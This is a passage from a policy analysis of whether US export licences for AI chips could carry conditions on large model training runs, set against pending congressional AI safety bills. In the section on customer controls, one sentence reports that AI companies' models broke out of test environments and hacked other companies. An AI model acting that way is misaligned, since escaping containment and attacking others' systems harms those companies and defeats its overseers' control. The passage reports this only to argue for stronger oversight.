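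The episode has mixed implications for a training rule. Annual licences strengthen BIS, which can revise the terms every year to keep up with new kinds of model. An operator whose supply ran out each December would also have more reason to take the half-yearly reports of 2024 seriously. But the companies lost their status for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An operator that had spent heavily on secure storage and honest reporting would see that good behaviour did not guarantee its status, and might reasonably spend less on its relationship with BIS and more on finding a second supplier.

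In a yearly negotiation, the government may also want other things that change from year to year, such as investment in American factories or help with a diplomatic dispute. Officials can trade away a training condition to get them, which makes it a poor basis for a safety rule that developers are supposed to plan around.

### Consent from host governments

In 2024, BIS described host-government assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The word "safe" could be broad enough to include a training rule, although the context suggests that BIS was mainly concerned with diversion and misuse.

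A government would find it much easier to let US officials count servers than to let them review a national laboratory's plans. The Emirati government may regard the laboratory's next model as a strategic asset and worry about revealing those plans to BIS, which also exists to protect American technological leadership. The French government might have the same worry about a French developer that trains at Sahra's site, so both the host government and the developer's home government would have an interest in what the developer tells BIS.

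In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the possibility of adding foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to them, in addition to its threats against countries. Governments may give in to such pressure over smuggled chips, since few want to defend smuggling in public. They would find it easier to resist a demand about how their own companies train models, particularly while the United States imposed no such duty at home.

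BIS's choice of the five added countries has already caused some suspicion. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for it. If BIS later offered those countries a "neutral" safety condition through the same licence system, their officials would have reason to ask why their neighbours were exempt.

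The host government would consent more readily if its own regulator received the notice and the assessment, and confirmed to BIS only that they met an agreed standard. BIS would learn less and would have to trust the other regulator. BIS might also have to help create that regulator, because many of the countries where chips need a licence have no agency that reviews advanced models.

### Whether BIS could enforce it

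In recent years BIS has posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad, each covering several countries. That number may have grown, but BIS announced no new inspectors in its summary of the November rule, which added five countries and a new class of data center to the officers' workload. Bureaucracy Times asks how the government will measure whether the new rules work. A rise in licence applications would not answer this, because companies could be filing more paperwork while just as many chips were diverted.

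The Megaspeed affair suggests that even counting chips is hard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in congressional hearings in early December 2026 that he had been unaware Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on an earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to the company, and afterwards disputed his answers. If Nvidia and Warren can't agree on what happened to the chips, BIS can hardly assume that its information about software will be better.

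A training rule would need far fewer inspections than a customer ban, because a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes 43 times as many chips as the November rule's capacity threshold. BIS expected ten applications for the Data Center VEU, and expected no more than 15 companies to be covered by its 2024 reporting proposal. Those numbers are out of date, but a small agency could visit even several times as many sites twice a year.

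The harder problem is still the lack of reviewers who understand AI. Without help from NIST or a separate reviewer, BIS could enforce the duty to submit an assessment but couldn't ensure that the assessment was good.

Penalties are less of a weakness. The 2018 Act caps civil penalties at a fixed sum, originally $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Sahra's chips cost $30,000 each, the shipments were worth $600 million, and the theoretical maximum could approach $1.2 billion. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Collecting an export fine in Abu Dhabi would be difficult, but BIS could also bar the company from receiving American exports without going through a foreign court.

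### Who would remain outside

If BIS restored the 2024 text and added a training condition, coverage would look like this:

| Where the developer trains | Would the condition apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any data center in the United States | Generally no | Nobody exports the chips |
| Germany, Japan or Poland | No | The chips need no licence, so the authorization is unavailable |
| Malaysia, with an American operator | Generally no | The operator is exempt from the new licence requirement if its suppliers file reports |
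| Malaysia, with a Malaysian operator | Yes, if the operator uses the authorization | The chips need a licence |
| The UAE or Saudi Arabia | Yes, if the operator uses the authorization | The chips need a licence |
| China or another D:5 country | No | The programme excludes these destinations |
| Anywhere, using only Chinese chips | No | The operator has no need of the authorization |

The places in the rows marked "no" contain most of the world's computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database was in the United States and about 15% in China. The rest of the world had roughly 10%, some of it in countries such as Germany and Japan. The database covered only part of the world's capacity, and the Gulf has built a great deal since. But even if the Gulf's share had grown to a tenth, the rule would still miss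 most of the places where someone could train a dangerous model.

There is no good reason to think the riskiest developers are concentrated in the Gulf. Leading American developers can train at home, and leading Chinese developers can train in China on whatever chips they can get. A developer that wanted to avoid the condition could usually move its training run elsewhere.

#### When the licence requirement ends

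A site that is already subject to the condition can also stop being covered. Section 748.15(h) ends the conditions on particular chips once they no longer need a licence for the data center's location. In the text the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in November 2024, the conditions also end if the chips become eligible for a licence exception, whose terms apply instead. The operator remains responsible for earlier violations, and BIS can still review its old records.

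Suppose an American laboratory starts its 290-day run at Sahra's site in January. In July, the US government decides that the UAE has solved its diversion problem and ends the licence requirement. The condition on Sahra's chips then lapses with more than 100 days of training left because BIS is more confident that nobody will ship the chips to China, even though the model is no safer.

The same thing could happen through a technical change. BIS defines controlled chips by performance. If it raised the threshold to reflect newer products, Sahra's older chips could drop out of the controls while still capable of a large training run. Training conditions would then stop applying first to the hardware operators had owned longest.

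Paragraph (h) refers to "item-specific conditions", so BIS could argue that a duty covering everything an operator hosts is a condition on the company, and would still apply once the operator's chips no longer needed permission. That reading is plausible, but it wouldn't help for long because the operator could then leave the programme. BIS could also amend paragraph (h), but it would then be trying to enforce the terms of an authorization that nobody needed.

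Brazil and Singapore became eligible for the programme in November 2026 because BIS feared that companies there would divert chips. The decision did not depend on whether anyone there was about to train a dangerous model.

#### A worldwide end-use control

BIS could reach further by using end-use controls instead of the Data Center VEU. Part 744 of the EAR already contains some, including the remote-access rule, that apply in countries where a chip would otherwise need no licence. BIS could add a similar section requiring a licence to supply chips anywhere abroad if the supplier knew that someone would use them for a training run above 10^26 operations, unless the developer had given notice, assessed the risks and secured the weights.

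Such a control would cover Germany and Japan as well as the UAE, and it would not lapse when one country's licence requirement ended. It could also apply to chips already in place if BIS treated the start of a large training run as a change of end use, as the November rule does when an operator takes on restricted customers. A neutral rule would work far better through this control than through an optional authorization.

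A general training rule would also revive the dispute of 2025, because Washington would be regulating the training that allied countries' companies do in their own countries, this time without an exemption for 19 favoured countries. The rule would still not cover American data centers or, in practice, Chinese chips. A broader rule would also carry more legal risk, since a court is more likely to object to a worldwide training code than to a clause in Sahra's letter. BIS chose the Data Center VEU's narrow coverage and could change it, but export law itself excludes training in the United States.

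### Would matching duties at home help?

Only Congress could fully repair that asymmetry at the federal level. By early December 2026 its members had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, and none had become law. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws. The differences are considerable:

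| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Bill announced 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards and tests before internal or external use |
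| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |

Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had published an outline two weeks earlier, on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, they promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

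The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Capitol Releases, the original bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

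That July text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also shows how a statute could treat developers from different countries alike, which export law struggles to do. It defined a frontier developer as an entity in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition did not mention the developer's country, so it could cover an Emirati laboratory that did business with Americans as easily as one in San Francisco. The revised bill may use different wording.

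#### How well the duties would match

A law of this kind would remove much of the unfairness in the illustrative condition. An American laboratory could no longer escape all federal scrutiny by moving a training run from Abu Dhabi to Texas, and US diplomats could tell the Emirati government that they demanded the same at home. The clause in the 2025 guidelines applied the same idea by tying limits on inference to limits in the United States.

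The timing would still differ. The MONITOR Act applies before release, and the main tests in the SAFE AI Act come before a company uses a model internally or externally. The illustrative condition requires notice and an assessment before a run passes the threshold. A laboratory in Texas might therefore train for nine months and then face a government test, while its competitor at Sahra's site would have to meet the notice and assessment requirements before it started.

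The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a true training rule. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input. If the Center set a domestic limit or notice requirement for large training runs, BIS could copy it word for word into approval letters, and the domestic and export duties would match.

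That is some way off. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months, and the draft has one Republican backer. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which may produce some domestic oversight sooner. But the White House could withdraw that deadline more easily than Congress could repeal a statute, as the history of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests.

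#### What would be left for export conditions to do

A broad statute would also make the export condition less necessary, because it would probably cover any developer that trained abroad and sold its model in the United States. The condition would add only developers that used American chips but had no American business, such as a Gulf laboratory that served only Gulf customers. It would also let the government check a developer's report against an operator's count of chips and hours.

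Congress could even bar the use of export law for a training rule. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version from Trahan's office, described the bill's emergency power as the "exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Because BIS is a federal actor, that provision might have barred it from pausing a training run on those grounds. It would probably still have allowed a notice duty, because notice does not restrict a model.

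The July bill set penalties of up to $10 million per day for violating an order, but it also gave developers protections that export law lacks. A developer could seek a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. If the final statute includes similar protections, a BIS rule that matched the statute's duties would need to match its procedures too. Otherwise, BIS would have difficulty explaining why a developer at Sahra's site should lose its computing power without a hearing.

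### The case for controlling customers and stopping there

People who favour customer control can accept most of these criticisms and conclude that BIS should abandon training rules. They believe the chip controls exist to keep hostile governments from gaining military and intelligence advantages, and that restricting who may buy or rent large numbers of chips serves that purpose directly. In their view, such restrictions require no judgment about a model that does not exist yet, and they take effect long before a training threshold would.

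They can add that safety duties would weaken the customer controls. Every extra condition gives operators a reason to consider Chinese chips and allied governments a reason to resist. BIS officers would also have less time to look for smugglers if they had to read risk assessments. The screening is already meant to leave only developers the United States is willing to supply. If a French or American company among them trains recklessly, the European Commission, California or a future federal regulator can deal with it under a law written for that purpose.

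This is a strong argument about what BIS should do first. If the agency must choose between tracing diverted chips and reviewing training plans, it should trace the chips, because it knows how to and nobody else has that job. The argument also explains the form of the November rule.

It is much less convincing as a claim that controlling who the customers are is enough. A permitted customer can train a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, have the model's weights stolen, or fail to control the model. In announcing the SAFE AI outline, Jacobs cited AI companies' own models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Screening out Chinese customers does not prevent such incidents.

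Relying on other laws also leaves a gap, because the European and Californian rules apply mainly to developers with a market or a presence there. A laboratory that trains in the Gulf and sells only in the region might be subject to neither, and a future federal statute might not reach it. A condition on the chips may then be the only outside check. BIS could fill the gap with a short clause on notice and weight security in its Gulf licences, with little disruption to its work on diversion. This safeguard would be regional, however, and would not bind the laboratory's competitors in Texas and Shenzhen.
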